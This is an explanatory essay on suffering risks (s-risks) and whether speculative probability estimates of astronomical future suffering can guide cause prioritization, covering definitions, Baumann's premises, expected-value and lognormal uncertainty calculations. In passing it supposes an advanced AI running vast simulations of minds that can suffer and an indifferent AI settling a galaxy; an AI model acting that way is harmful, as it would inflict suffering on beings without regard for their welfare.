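# Can speculative estimates of suffering risks guide cause prioritization?

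## What is an s-risk estimate, and what would it mean to set priorities by one?

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a possible future in which suffering occurs on an astronomical scale, far beyond all the suffering on Earth so far. The small literature on s-risks is by philosophers and researchers close to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. Some of these writers rank s-risks among the most important problems, partly because multiplying even a modest probability by harm on that scale gives an enormous product. But nobody can observe the probability, and informed people disagree widely about it. Whether such an estimate can guide what people work on is a question in ethics and decision theory, and the answer may depend on how they want to use it.

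The usual definition comes from *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), an essay by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organization that works mainly on s-risks. It defines s-risks as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". "Significant" here means relative to expected future suffering, and the essay counts only suffering that someone's actions could affect. A person who already expects a terrible future therefore needs a larger event before calling it an s-risk. Other writers set the threshold relative to past suffering. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, quotes a version that requires severe suffering "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". The choice of threshold matters a good deal for the estimates.

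Under either wording, an s-risk can occur in a future that is mostly good. Althaus and Gloor imagine an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10^35 happy ones, or one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones. They count this event as an s-risk but not as an existential risk, the older category for events that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential.

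Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, sorts s-risks by how they would come about. An incidental s-risk is a side effect of pursuing some other goal. An advanced AI system might run huge numbers of simulations to predict what other agents will do, and the simulated minds might be able to suffer. An agential s-risk involves intentional harm, as when a sadistic ruler gains technology that multiplies the harm they can do. A natural s-risk arises without any powerful agent. An example would be animals on many planets living with the hunger, disease and predation that wild animals face on Earth. (If humans had carried the animals there, Baumann would class it as incidental.) He finds natural s-risks the least worrying, partly because nobody has observed any alien life.

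Factory farming is not an s-risk by Baumann's definition, which requires suffering several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) greater than today's, even though people were killing about 70 billion land animals a year for meat by 2020, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*. Baumann treats farming as a precedent for incidental s-risks. He also warns that his examples are informed guesses and that all of them together might make up only a small fraction of s-risks. An estimate made by listing scenarios and adding them up could therefore miss most of the total.

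### Credences and expected value

When someone says that an s-risk has a 1% chance of happening, the figure is a subjective probability, or credence, which is a number for how confident the speaker is. It is not based on how often such events have happened in the past. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* notes that philosophers routinely represent opinion this way. A person with a credence of 1% is as confident of the event as she would be of drawing the only red ball from an urn of a hundred. Two people can look at the same evidence and hold different credences without either having made a calculation error, and with s-risks no feedback shows who was closer.

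Expected value combines credences with stakes by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. In an invented example, a future much like the present contains 1 unit of suffering and an s-risk contains 1,000. If someone gives a 50% chance to a future with no severe suffering, 49% to a future like the present, and 1% to the s-risk, the expected suffering is 0 + 0.49 + 10 = 10.49 units, and about 95% of it comes from the s-risk, the least likely outcome.

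If the credence in the s-risk is instead one in 100,000, and the difference is added to the credence in a future like the present, the s-risk contributes 0.01 units out of about 0.51, or roughly 2%. Only the credences differ between the two calculations, and it is not obvious what evidence would justify holding one credence in the s-risk rather than the other.

### What the probability leaves out

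Cause prioritization means comparing problems to decide which should get the next unit of money or work. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, splits the comparison into scale (how much good solving the problem would do), solvability, often called tractability (what fraction of the problem would be solved by doubling the resources spent on it), and neglectedness (how few resources the problem already gets).

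The three factors multiply together to give the good that an extra dollar does. Let *I* be the value of solving the whole problem, *R* the resources already going to it, and *p*(*r*) the fraction solved with resources *r*. An extra dollar then does *I* × *p*′(*R*) of good, where *p*′ is the rate at which the solved fraction rises with resources. Multiplying and dividing by *R* gives *I* × [*R* × *p*′(*R*)] × (1/*R*), which is scale, times the progress from a proportional increase in effort, times neglectedness.

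The probability that an s-risk will happen affects only *I*, since the scale of a risk is its expected harm. Solvability involves a different probability, the chance that the work succeeds. 80,000 Hours gives a 10% chance of solving all of a problem the same score as a guaranteed 10% reduction. An s-risk could therefore be fairly likely and still be a poor target if nobody knows how to make it less likely.

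In a talk to effective altruists, published as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017), Max Daniel rejected the argument that preventing s-risks is the best thing to do because they are the worst risks. S-risks are by definition the worst in how many beings they affect and how badly, but that doesn't determine their probability, tractability or neglectedness.

Neglectedness is the easiest of these to check. 80,000 Hours' *'S-risks'* puts the number of people working explicitly on the problem at fewer than 50 worldwide. The problem may be less neglected than that figure suggests, because people who work on AI safety or international cooperation for other reasons may also be reducing s-risks, and future people may take up the work. Tractability is much harder to judge. Althaus and Gloor argue that a wonderful future requires hitting a bull's-eye, while steering away from whole classes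 of terrible futures could be easier. This is a fairly abstract reason for hope, and the Center's own beginner's guide says only that s-risks "might be" more solvable than other long-term problems and that this is unclear.

Funders do not always weight the factors equally. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, reports in *Strategic Cause Selection* that over a decade its staff came to put significantly more weight on importance (their word for scale) and somewhat less on tractability, which they found hard to judge in advance. That shift looks sensible for lead poisoning, where researchers can count deaths. For s-risks, it would put more weight on scale, the factor that relies on a guess.

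### Baumann's three premises

Even a good estimate of the probability of s-risks would not make them a priority for everyone. In *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*, Baumann (2020) identifies three other beliefs that the case for prioritizing them depends on, and treats each as a matter of degree.

**Longtermism** is the view that effects on the far future matter most, or are among what matters most, in choosing what to do now. Its defenders say that a being's welfare counts the same whenever it lives, and that future beings will probably far outnumber present ones. The main objection is that nobody can predictably influence events so far away. In Baumann's version, if the future holds a billion times as many people, the stakes are a billion times higher, but each person's share of influence is a billion times smaller because that many more people affect the outcome. The two effects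 seem to cancel exactly, unless people today are in an exceptional position. They may be, to some extent, because almost everyone in a long future would come after us, and we can influence them while they cannot influence us. As a middle course, Baumann suggests trying to leave civilization in a better state one or two centuries from now.

**Suffering focus** gives preventing severe suffering priority over other goals, such as creating happiness. Whether someone accepts this priority depends partly on values and partly on factual beliefs. Althaus and Gloor's future of 10^35 happy and 10^25 unhappy beings looks like a triumph to someone who thinks great happiness can outweigh great suffering one for one, but a catastrophe to someone who thinks nothing can outweigh extreme suffering. Someone with ordinary values could also prioritize preventing suffering because they believe that the future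 will probably go badly, or that preventing suffering takes fewer resources than creating happiness. Baumann grants that the world has improved on many measures and that few people want to cause harm, but he considers this weak evidence about the far future and cites the growth of factory farming as evidence against it.

**Worst-case focus** is the claim that expected suffering is best reduced by preventing the worst outcomes, rather than by improving typical ones. With the invented numbers above, cutting the 1% risk by a tenth, to 0.9%, removes about 1 unit of expected suffering, while eliminating all suffering in futures like the present removes only 0.49. But with the credence of one in 100,000, eliminating the s-risk altogether removes just 0.01 units, and the priorities reverse. How much expected suffering lies in the worst outcomes is disputed, and Baumann supports a moderate but not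 exclusive focus on them.

He judges each premise "plausible, but not unassailable", and endorses moderate versions but not the strong ones. He therefore thinks further work on s-risks is valuable, "but not orders of magnitude more valuable than other work". This is much more modest than the conclusion from multiplication alone. It also seems right, because the case needs all three premises, so doubts about one add to doubts about the others.

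Some people are concerned about s-risks for other reasons. The philosopher Knutsson considers who bears a risk, whether they consented, and who stands to gain, rather than applying a general theory such as utilitarianism. He finds it especially wrong to expose someone to extreme suffering for another's "pure benefit", meaning a benefit that relieves nothing bad. His argument still requires the risk to be real, but it depends much less on the risk's exact size.

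### Three uses of a number

People put s-risk estimates to at least three uses, and the precision each one requires is very different.

One use of an s-risk estimate is to show that a problem deserves attention, and a rough lower bound is enough for that. The Center for Reducing Suffering, which published Baumann's essays, says that the probability of such scenarios is "not negligible" and that people who want to help effectively should therefore consider the problem a top priority. In its answers to common questions, it adds that every scenario anyone can name may be highly unlikely while the chance of some s-risk or other is still appreciable. This reasoning is sound. A hundred independent scenarios with a probability of 0.1% each give a 9.5% chance that at least one occurs. But if each has a probability of one in a million, the total is only 0.01%. The argument is a reason not to dismiss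 unlikely scenarios one at a time, but it doesn't establish how probable each one is.

Ranking s-risks against other problems requires comparative estimates, and specialists disagree on how likely s-risks are compared with extinction. Daniel argued in his talk that s-risks are not much less likely than human extinction caused by AI. 80,000 Hours guesses that they are much less likely than extinction, which is part of why it concentrates on extinction. Some of this disagreement may come from different definitions, since 80,000 Hours is judging the likelihood of outcomes worse than extinction, and it thinks suffering on a very large scale may well occur in futures that are not that bad.

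Estimates can contain a fair amount of error without changing the ranking of two problems if the gap between them is wide. 80,000 Hours scores problems on a scale where two points mean a factor of ten. It is reasonably confident in a difference of four points, a factor of 100, and treats three points or fewer, a factor of about 30 or less, as a close call. Its scores sometimes imply that one problem is 10,000 times more pressing than another, but it does not believe the true differences are that large.

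Errors in an s-risk estimate do the most damage when the estimate is used to size a budget. 80,000 Hours thinks that returns to extra spending most likely diminish logarithmically, so that each doubling of resources buys about the same amount of progress. Under that assumption, the good done by the last dollar spent on a problem is proportional to the problem's scale times its solvability, divided by the money it already receives. A planner who wants the last dollar to do equal good everywhere must then fund each problem in proportion to its scale times its solvability. Any error in the probability therefore changes a problem's funding relative to other problems by the same factor. Suppose this product is a tenth as large for s-risks as for the only other problem. S-risks then get about 9% of the money. If their true probability is a thousand times higher, they should get 99%, and if it is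 a thousand times lower, about 0.01%.

Coefficient Giving does not set budgets by such a formula. Its staff interview experts, write a literature review, sometimes make exploratory grants, and launch a fund only if they find enough good giving opportunities. Lead poisoning met that standard. It causes over 1.5 million deaths a year, drew only $10–15 million in annual philanthropy, and has known remedies whose effect blood tests can measure. The fund spent $42 million in its first year. There is no death count or blood test for s-risks, and Althaus and Gloor argue that "significant resources" should go to reducing them but name no sum.

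## Why do estimates of future suffering differ by so many orders of magnitude?

People usually arrive at a figure for future suffering by multiplying several guesses together, and an error in any one guess passes straight through to the total. For a single scenario, such as factory farming spreading to many planets, the calculation looks like this:

*E* = *p* × *N* × *s* × *f* × *i* × *d*

Here *p* is the probability that the scenario happens, *N* is the number of beings alive in it, *s* is the chance that those beings are sentient (able to feel anything), *f* is the share who suffer, *i* is how intense their suffering is, and *d* is how long it lasts. Adding up *E* over every scenario gives the expected suffering in the whole future. Few writers on s-risks estimate all six values, but anyone who claims that s-risks outweigh other problems is assuming something about their product.

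Astronomy and biology put some bounds on *N*, but there is almost nothing to measure for *f* and *i*, and most published numbers are illustrative.

### How many beings will exist

The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated in 2014 that at least 10^35 human lives could exist in the future, and at least 10^58 if some are digital persons, meaning minds that run on computers and matter morally as much as people do. These figures describe how many lives physics would allow. In *How many lives does the future hold?*, Newberry (2021) instead tried to estimate how many lives to expect, by multiplying how long civilization lasts by how many people live in each century.

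If humanity stays on Earth, he assumes it lasts about a million years, a plausible lifespan for a mammal species, with 11 billion lives per century, or roughly 10^14 lives in total. For a settled Solar System, he multiplies Earth's population by about two billion, the ratio of the Sun's total power output to the power that sustains life on Earth, and assumes civilization lasts around 2.5 billion years. For digital persons, he divides 1% of the Sun's output by 20 watts, the power a human brain runs on. Larger scenarios repeat the calculation for more stars, up to all those in the affectable universe, the region that people could ever influence.

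| Newberry's scenario | Biological lives | Digital lives |
|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar System | 10^27 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10^36 | 10^45 |
| Affectable universe | 10^45 | 10^54 |

His lowest figure for Earth, based only on the track record of our species, is 10^13, so the scenarios span 41 orders of magnitude.

Calculating an expected number of future beings requires a credence for each scenario. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, take most of their scenarios from Newberry and argue that any reasonable estimate is at least 10^24. They also use a low estimate of 10^18, which corresponds to a one-in-a-billion credence that biological humans fill the Solar System and no credence in anything bigger, and a restricted estimate of 10^14, which rules out space settlement and digital minds altogether. Very small differences in credence therefore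 produce a gap of ten orders of magnitude. The largest scenario that someone doesn't rule out tends to supply nearly all of the total, so the estimate depends mostly on how firmly they reject the scenarios they know least about.

Newberry's own total is about 10^30. He also runs his model for a sceptic who gives Solar System settlement a chance of one in 10,000 and anything larger no chance, and he reports 10^28 lives. But one in 10,000 times 10^27 is only 10^23, and the sceptic's tiny allowance for digital persons adds almost nothing to that. The other five orders of magnitude may come from the way the model samples its inputs, or they may be a mistake. (Newberry calls his report a working draft that likely contains errors.)

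All of these figures count lives, good or bad, so for s-risks they mostly give an upper bound. Even that bound isn't firm, because Newberry counts in "human-life-equivalents", and a future in which wild animals live on many planets could contain far more beings than his figures, each perhaps counting for less than a human.

### Whether they can suffer

Digital minds add at most nine orders of magnitude to Newberry's totals, so it matters a great deal whether they would feel anything. Greaves and MacAskill note that the leading theories in philosophy of mind support the idea that consciousness need not be biological. Newberry relies on surveys from 2014 and 2016 in which most machine learning experts expected computers to match human abilities eventually. This evidence is indirect, because a machine could do every job better than a person and still feel nothing. Newberry accepts that digital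 persons are somewhat less likely than machines with human-level abilities, and concludes only that people should give the possibility of digital persons more than negligible credence.

Doubting digital sentience lowers an estimate of future suffering much less than ruling it out. A 1% chance of digital sentience multiplies the digital total by 0.01, which lowers it by two orders of magnitude. If someone is certain that computers can't feel, the digital total disappears entirely, and the estimate for a settled Milky Way falls by nine orders of magnitude.

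### How many suffer, how badly and for how long

No published range for the share of beings who suffer is based on data. Illustrations range from Althaus and Gloor's one unhappy being per ten billion happy ones to a future in which everyone is in torment, a spread of ten orders of magnitude.

The share of future beings who suffer might be low, because future people will presumably aim for good outcomes and very few will aim for terrible ones. Things would have to go wrong in specific ways for most beings to suffer. The best evidence for a high share is how people treat animals now. They slaughter about nine land animals a year for every living human, mostly without wanting to hurt them. Forecasters who include the animals under human control will therefore expect a much larger share of sufferers than those who look only at humans. The two groups may agree on every fact about the present and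 still differ by several orders of magnitude, because they disagree about which part of the present the future will resemble.

Suffering can vary in duration by nearly seven orders of magnitude, since 80 years of pain last about eight million times as long as a five-minute headache. Intensity is harder to compare because it has no agreed units. One person might judge torture a hundred times worse per minute than a headache and another a million times worse, and there is no way to measure who is right. Some people who work on s-risks hold lexical views, on which no number of mild pains adds up to one case of extreme suffering. They can't use the product above unless it counts extreme suffering separately.

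### How probable the scenarios are

Numerical probabilities for s-risks are rare. Rozas (2023), reviewing Baumann's *Avoiding the Worst* (2022), reports that Baumann puts the probability at no less than 0.1%. Max Daniel claims that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI, which implies a higher figure. Greaves and MacAskill report that expert judgments of the chance of an existential catastrophe from superintelligent AI tend to fall between 1% and 10%, so someone who accepts both claims might put s-risks at around 1%. 80,000 Hours disagrees with Daniel and would presumably go lower.

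The published figures run from a floor of 0.1% to perhaps a few percent, which is less than two orders of magnitude. That is much narrower than the spread in the other factors, but it isn't reassuring, because only a handful of people have offered any figure and many of them know each other's work. Pandemics are a useful comparison because they have a long historical record. Greaves and MacAskill cite a 2017 paper by Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who used three methods to estimate the risk of an extinction-level pandemic in the next hundred years and got answers from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50, a spread of four orders of magnitude. Greaves and MacAskill set aside the highest estimate, because its model has known flaws, and average the other two to about 1 in 22,000. Since one pair of careful researchers can get such different answers about pandemics, the narrower range for s-risks probably reflects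 how few people have tried to estimate them.

### What counts as an s-risk

Some of the disagreement about probability comes from people using different thresholds, either a history-based one set by past suffering on Earth or a relative one set by expected future suffering.

Suppose Ana gives a 10% chance to humanity settling the Milky Way, with 10^36 lives. In most of those futures she expects one being in ten billion to suffer severely, which makes 10^26 sufferers. But in 1% of the settlement futures, or 0.1% of all futures, she expects one being in a thousand to suffer severely, which makes 10^33. Her expected number of sufferers is about 10^30, and nearly all of it comes from that 0.1% of futures.

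About 100 billion people, or 10^11, have ever lived. If the history-based threshold is set a billion times higher to leave room for animals, at 10^20 lives of severe suffering, all of Ana's galactic futures exceed it, so she puts the probability of an s-risk at 10%. If the relative threshold is set at a tenth of the suffering she expects, or 10^29, only the bad futures exceed it, and the probability is 0.1%. The change of definition lowers her estimate by a factor of 100, even though her beliefs about the future are the same. Althaus and Gloor's example of an s-risk, with 10^25 unhappy beings, dates from the older, history-based wording and would not count under the relative one, given Ana's expectations.

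One commenter on an effective altruism forum objects that the history-based threshold puts hellish futures in the same category as far smaller harms. The commenter imagines a civilization spread over many galaxies in which one person in 100 billion gets a headache each year, and another in which everyone is tortured all the time. Both are s-risks by that definition. The share of people affected differs by eleven orders of magnitude, and torture is also worse than a headache and lasts longer. Existential risks don't vary like this, because their definition requires a drastic loss relative to what humanity could achieve. The commenter concludes that even someone who cares only about suffering should nearly ignore the headaches if there is a non-negligible chance of torture on that scale.

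One reply was that the definition of existential risk looks just as loose to someone focused on suffering, since it groups human extinction with permanent dystopia. That is fair, but it doesn't justify the history-based threshold. The Center on Long-Term Risk changed its definition partly because of feedback like this.

Rozas raises a similar problem with using total suffering as the measure. He imagines a universe full of amazing lives in which everyone feels a very mild unpleasant sensation for a few minutes. With enough beings, this future is a very serious s-risk by Baumann's definition. Rozas considers measuring average well-being or counting the lives that are bad overall instead, but admits that each alternative also has unpalatable implications.

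His other complaint pulls in the opposite direction. He finds the threshold vague, and too restrictive because it excludes the rise of industrial animal farming. He would drop the requirement that the suffering be unprecedented and call any future with "substantial amounts of suffering" an s-risk. That seems reasonable for someone who wants to draw attention to a neglected kind of harm, but it would make the probability of an s-risk close to useless, because more decades of factory farming would qualify and those are nearly certain. A probability is meaningful only alongside the amount of suffering it refers to, so it would help if people published the chance of exceeding several different amounts instead of a single figure for "an s-risk".

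### What multiplying best guesses hides

A simpler approach is to multiply best guesses for each factor and call the answer rough. Astronomers did this for decades with a question that has the same structure, which is how many detectable civilizations the galaxy contains. They usually used the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, including the rate at which stars form, the fraction of suitable planets where life begins, and how long a civilization stays detectable. These estimates bear on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that the galaxy has so many stars that intelligent life ought to be common, yet nobody has seen any sign of it.

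Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the paradox comes largely from multiplying point estimates, which are single best guesses with no range around them. In their toy example, the chance that a civilization arises at a given star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each factor is 0.1, so the product of the nine best guesses is one in a billion. On that estimate, a galaxy with 100 billion stars should contain about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it contains none is 3.7 × 10^-44.

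They then redo the calculation many times, drawing each factor at random from its range. The galaxy is empty in 21.45% of the draws. The average number of civilizations is still 100, but a minority of draws with very high products raises that average, and the median is about nine. Several low factors occur together quite often, which makes their product small enough to leave the galaxy empty. The point estimates made this outcome look impossible, though it happens about a fifth of the time.

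Sandberg and colleagues report that published estimates of the number of civilizations span 11 orders of magnitude. When they mix and match the values that different scientists have published for each factor, the results have a lower tail that spans more than 30 orders. They also think the published values themselves are overconfident. They find that the rate of star formation is uncertain by less than one order of magnitude, but that the fraction of planets where life begins could be uncertain by 200, because nobody knows how hard it is for chemistry to produce a living thing.

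For s-risks, the spread in published estimates is more like a minimum for the real uncertainty than a measure of it. Physics places some constraints on future population, as it does on the number of stars, but the share of beings who suffer is harder to constrain, like the probability that life originates. The analogy is imperfect because astronomers can observe the sky, and seeing no sign of alien life counts against the highest estimates, whereas we have no observations of the future.

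*Dissolving AI Risk* takes a similar approach to another speculative risk, catastrophe from out-of-control AI. Bates's best estimate of that risk is about 1.6%, but he warns that "means are misleading" when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. Means can mislead about typical outcomes, but expected suffering is itself a mean, and rare high values can make up most of it.

### A worked example with four factors

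Uncertain factors don't combine the way most people would guess. Suppose the amount of future suffering is the product of four factors: the number of beings, the share who are sentient and suffer, the intensity of their suffering, and its duration. Suppose each factor has a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Suppose also that the 90% ranges, which leave out the lowest and highest 5%, are 10, 4, 3 and 3 orders of magnitude wide. These widths are invented, and the first two are much narrower than the spreads above.

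If the four factors are independent, the 90% range of their product is narrower than the 20 orders of magnitude you get by adding their individual ranges, because a high value of one will often meet a low value of another. The chance that all four land in their top 5% at once is 0.05^4, or one in 160,000. The product's 90% range would span 20 orders only if all four always ran high or low together.

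The correct width follows from logarithms. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and when independent quantities add up, their variances add up too. The width of a 90% range is proportional to the square root of the variance, so the widths combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

√(10² + 4² + 3² + 3²) = √134 ≈ 11.6 orders of magnitude

The full 20 orders would cover about 99.5% of the probability instead of 90%.

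The widest factor, population, dominates the total range, contributing 100 of the 134 under the square root. Learning the share, intensity and duration exactly would shrink the range only from 11.6 orders of magnitude to 10, while learning only the population exactly would shrink it to 5.8. So work on the narrower factors, such as how to compare intensities, does little to reduce the total range while the number of beings remains so uncertain.

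The example also shows where an s-risk probability could come from. Suppose the central estimate of future suffering is a thousand times too small to count as an s-risk. Someone who multiplied best guesses would conclude that no s-risk is coming. But a 90% range of 11.6 orders corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.5 orders, and with that much uncertainty the chance of crossing the threshold is about 20%. If the threshold is a thousand times higher still, the chance falls to about 4%. (A lognormal distribution is only an approximation here, because the share of beings who suffer can't exceed one.)

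### Correlated factors

The assumption that these factors are independent is probably false, because digital sentience would raise several of them at once. Greaves and MacAskill note that digital minds could survive interstellar travel more easily than people, live in more kinds of places, and get more conscious life out of the same energy. Digital minds might also be easier to copy and exploit, which could raise the share who suffer. Newberry's model treats digital persons and space settlement as independent, which he says is if anything conservative, because digital persons would make settlement simpler.

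Positive correlation between the factors widens the range. If every pair of factors in the example has a correlation of 0.5, the product's 90% range grows from 11.6 orders of magnitude to about 16.3, and with perfect correlation it reaches 20. The mean also grows, because large populations then tend to have a large share of sufferers.

The range of estimates narrows if larger populations tend to have a smaller share of sufferers. A civilization may need good institutions and peaceful cooperation to settle a galaxy, and those same qualities might keep the share low. If population and share have a correlation of −0.5 and the other factors are independent, the range is about 9.7 orders of magnitude. It isn't obvious whether this effect is stronger than any that push the correlation the other way. The argument about institutions seems weaker to the extent that a single ruler or an indifferent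 AI system could settle a galaxy, and it is less reassuring about animals and digital minds, which the institutions might not protect.

### Why the ranges don't narrow with time

Estimates of most risks improve as data come in, and asteroids are the clearest case. By 2012, NASA's Spaceguard Survey had tracked over 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometer across. Greaves and MacAskill cite an estimate of 1 in 150 million for the remaining risk that one of 10 kilometers or more hits Earth in the next century. Data also help estimate the risk of human extinction from natural causes, even though it has never happened. Newberry cites work that infers from how long our species has survived that this risk is probably below 1 in 87,000 per year. The lifespans of other mammal species and the dates of mass extinctions provide a check on that figure.

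S-risks have no base rate, meaning no frequency of similar past events to start from. Humanity's long record without an s-risk is weak evidence about the future, because most of the scenarios need technology that nobody has had before, such as space settlement or digital minds. Factory farming is a precedent of sorts, but one case isn't enough to estimate a frequency. Newberry has the same difficulty estimating future population and notes that there is less evidence for the larger scenarios.

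Forecasters also get almost no feedback on these estimates. Suppose one forecaster gives s-risks a 10% chance over the next thousand years and another gives 0.01%, and each spreads the probability evenly over time. Their estimates for the next century are then 1% and 0.001%. If the century passes without an s-risk, the first forecaster had given that outcome a 99% chance and the second 99.999%, so an observer who began with even odds between them would now favor the second by only about 1.01 to 1. Neither forecaster can learn from mistakes as a weather forecaster does, so any correction for unreliability has to come from somewhere other than their track records.

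More thinking can even widen the range. Including digital persons raised Newberry's figure for a settled Milky Way from 10^36 lives to 10^45. Ideas nobody has had yet could similarly widen the range for the number of beings or the ways they might suffer. Research could still narrow the uncertainty about a few factors. If scientists established that computers can't be conscious, the top of Newberry's range would fall by nine orders of magnitude, though the range would still span 32.

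## How much of the expected suffering lies in the worst outcomes?

People who agree on the expected amount of future suffering could still disagree about which futures it comes from. If a few terrible futures account for most of it, preventing them is probably the best way to reduce it, but if most of it comes from ordinary futures, making those a little better might do more good. The Center on Long-Term Risk's beginner's guide uses Lukas Gloor's simple way of comparing the two options. He considers three kinds of future: one with no severe suffering, one with about as much as now, and one with an astronomical amount.

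### Three futures

Suppose, as in the earlier example of expected value, that the future with no severe suffering contains 0 units of suffering, the one like the present contains 1, and the astronomical one contains 1,000. Moving one percentage point of probability from the future like the present to the one with no severe suffering reduces expected suffering by 0.01 units. Moving one point from the astronomical future to the one like the present reduces it by 9.99 units, 999 times as much, however likely the astronomical future is.

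Nobody can take a percentage point off a risk of one in 100,000, so this is a weaker argument for worst-case focus than it looks. It seems more realistic to assume that a given effort removes a fixed fraction, say a tenth, of whatever risk it targets. If a future like the present has a probability of 49%, preventing the astronomical future then matters most only when its probability is above about one in 2,000. If the astronomical future contains a million units instead of a thousand, one in two million is enough. Without knowing which size is right, we can't say to within a factor of 1,000 how probable an s-risk has to be before it comes first.

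The guide gives two reasons to expect less from improving typical futures. First, future people may get rid of familiar kinds of suffering without help from people today. Health and life satisfaction have improved, moral concern has widened to include more kinds of beings, and cultivated meat could end the demand for farmed animals. Second, the observable universe seems to contain very little suffering compared with what it could contain, since nobody appears to have settled space and filled it with minds. This supports assigning a large number of units to the astronomical future but doesn't show that such a future is likely. The argument from progress is more useful, though the guide notes that this progress may not extend to wild animals. The guide also mentions reasons to think s-risks very improbable, such as the lack of direct evidence for them and that most intelligent agents have goals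 other than causing suffering.

### The extreme outcome dominance hypothesis

In reality there is a continuum of possible futures. Baumann deals with this in *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?*, where he proposes the "extreme outcome dominance hypothesis". Imagine lining up all possible futures from the most suffering to the least. Let *S*(ω) be the suffering in future ω, and *P* the probability distribution over futures. The expected suffering that comes from the worst fraction α is

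*D*(α) = ∫ *S*(ω) d*P*(ω), taken over the worst fraction α of futures.

Dividing this by *D*(1), the expected suffering from all futures, gives the share that the worst fraction accounts for. The hypothesis might then mean that the worst 1% of futures account for more than half of expected suffering, or that the worst 5% account for more than 80%. Baumann says these thresholds are arbitrary.

Baumann also suggests measuring concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 if every future contains the same amount of suffering, and close to 1 if a tiny fraction of futures contain almost all of it. Estimates for global income range from 0.61 to 0.68, and Baumann suggests 0.75 as a threshold for his hypothesis. The coefficient is 0.5 for an exponential distribution. For a lognormal distribution, it is 0.52 if the spread parameter σ is 1, and 0.84 if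 σ is 2. For a Pareto distribution, the usual model of wealth and other very unequal quantities, it is 1/(2*k* − 1), where *k* is the Pareto index, so it approaches 1 as *k* falls towards 1. Baumann finds that distributions with high coefficients are not particularly common, but do occur.

For s-risks, the share of the total in the worst 1% of outcomes is a better measure than the Gini coefficient, which is a poor guide to the very worst outcomes. An exponential distribution, a lognormal with σ = 1 and a Pareto with an index of 1.5 all have Gini coefficients of about 0.5, but the worst 1% of outcomes account for about 6% of the total in the exponential, 9% in the lognormal and 22% in the Pareto.

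The result also depends on what counts as one outcome. Suppose suffering is proportional to the size of the universe, and there is a 1% chance that the universe is a million times larger than people think. The 1% of cases with a large universe then hold 99.99% of expected suffering, but this doesn't help anyone decide what to work on, because nobody can change the universe's size. Baumann would rather compare states that the world might settle into, which differ in who holds power, how well they cooperate and what technology they have, and average over unknowns such as the size of the universe. If the only relevant difference is whether rulers are kind or cruel, each is equally likely, and cruel rulers cause ten times as much suffering, then the worst 1% of outcomes hold less than 2% of the total. Baumann considers this way of counting more relevant, but he thinks his hypothesis is less likely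 to hold under it.

### How much the worst 1% hold

Baumann suggests modeling future suffering as the product of many independent factors, such as how much powerful groups cooperate and what they value. This produces a lognormal distribution. The share of expected suffering that lies in the worst outcomes then depends almost entirely on σ, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of suffering, but he leaves its value open.

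For a lognormal distribution, the share of the total held by the worst 1% is

Φ(σ − 2.33),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a quantity with a standard bell curve is below *x*. The logarithm of suffering follows a bell curve, and the worst 1% of futures start 2.33 standard deviations above its center. To find out where the expected suffering lies, each future has to count in proportion to how much suffering it contains. For a lognormal distribution, this weighting moves the whole bell curve up by σ standard deviations without changing its shape. The cutoff is then 2.33 − σ standard deviations above the new center, and the part of the curve beyond it is Φ(σ − 2.33).

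| σ | Width of the 90% range | Gini coefficient | Share held by the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a factor of 27 | 0.52 | 9% |
| 2 | a factor of 720 | 0.84 | 37% |
| 2.3 | a factor of 2,000 | 0.90 | 49% |
| 4.2 | six orders of magnitude | 0.997 | 97% |
| 8.1 | 11.6 orders of magnitude | almost 1 | almost 100% |

Baumann doubts that outcomes span more than about six orders of magnitude once he averages over the unknowns. He doesn't say how much of the distribution this span covers. If it covers nearly all of it, three standard deviations on each side of the center, then σ is 2.3 and the worst 1% of outcomes account for about half of expected suffering. If it covers only the middle 90%, σ is 4.2 and the worst 1% account for 97%.

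He would spend a large part of the available money and effort on preventing worst cases, but not all of it. This fits if the worst outcomes hold half of the expected suffering, but not if they hold 97%, unless they are also much harder to prevent. He thinks they might be, since some futures may contain so much suffering because it is hard to prevent there. But six orders of magnitude is already a very wide span, so doubting that outcomes span more than that is a weak argument for moderation. The 90% range would have to be as narrow as three orders of magnitude for the worst 1% to hold only about 40% of the expected suffering.

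### Mean and median

The four-factor example has a 90% range of 11.6 orders of magnitude, which gives a σ of about 8.1. Baumann might average over the number of beings if nobody can influence it. This narrows the 90% range to 5.8 orders of magnitude, but the worst 1% of outcomes still account for about 96% of expected suffering.

With all four factors included, the mean amount of suffering is about 10^14 times the median, which is the amount that the future is as likely to exceed as to fall short of. This ratio is e^(σ²/2) for a lognormal distribution. The chance that the future contains at least as much suffering as the mean is only about one in 40,000.

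In an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Althaus and Gloor note a similar gap for happiness. They think the future contains more happiness than suffering in expectation, if extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally, but that the median future is less likely to be positive. Most of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely scenarios with vast amounts of it.

The mean in the four-factor example depends on futures that nobody had in mind when choosing the ranges. Half of the expected suffering comes from futures with a total probability of about 3 in 10^16, each with at least 28 orders of magnitude more suffering than the median future. A lognormal distribution has no upper limit, so it gives some probability to amounts of suffering that may well be physically impossible.

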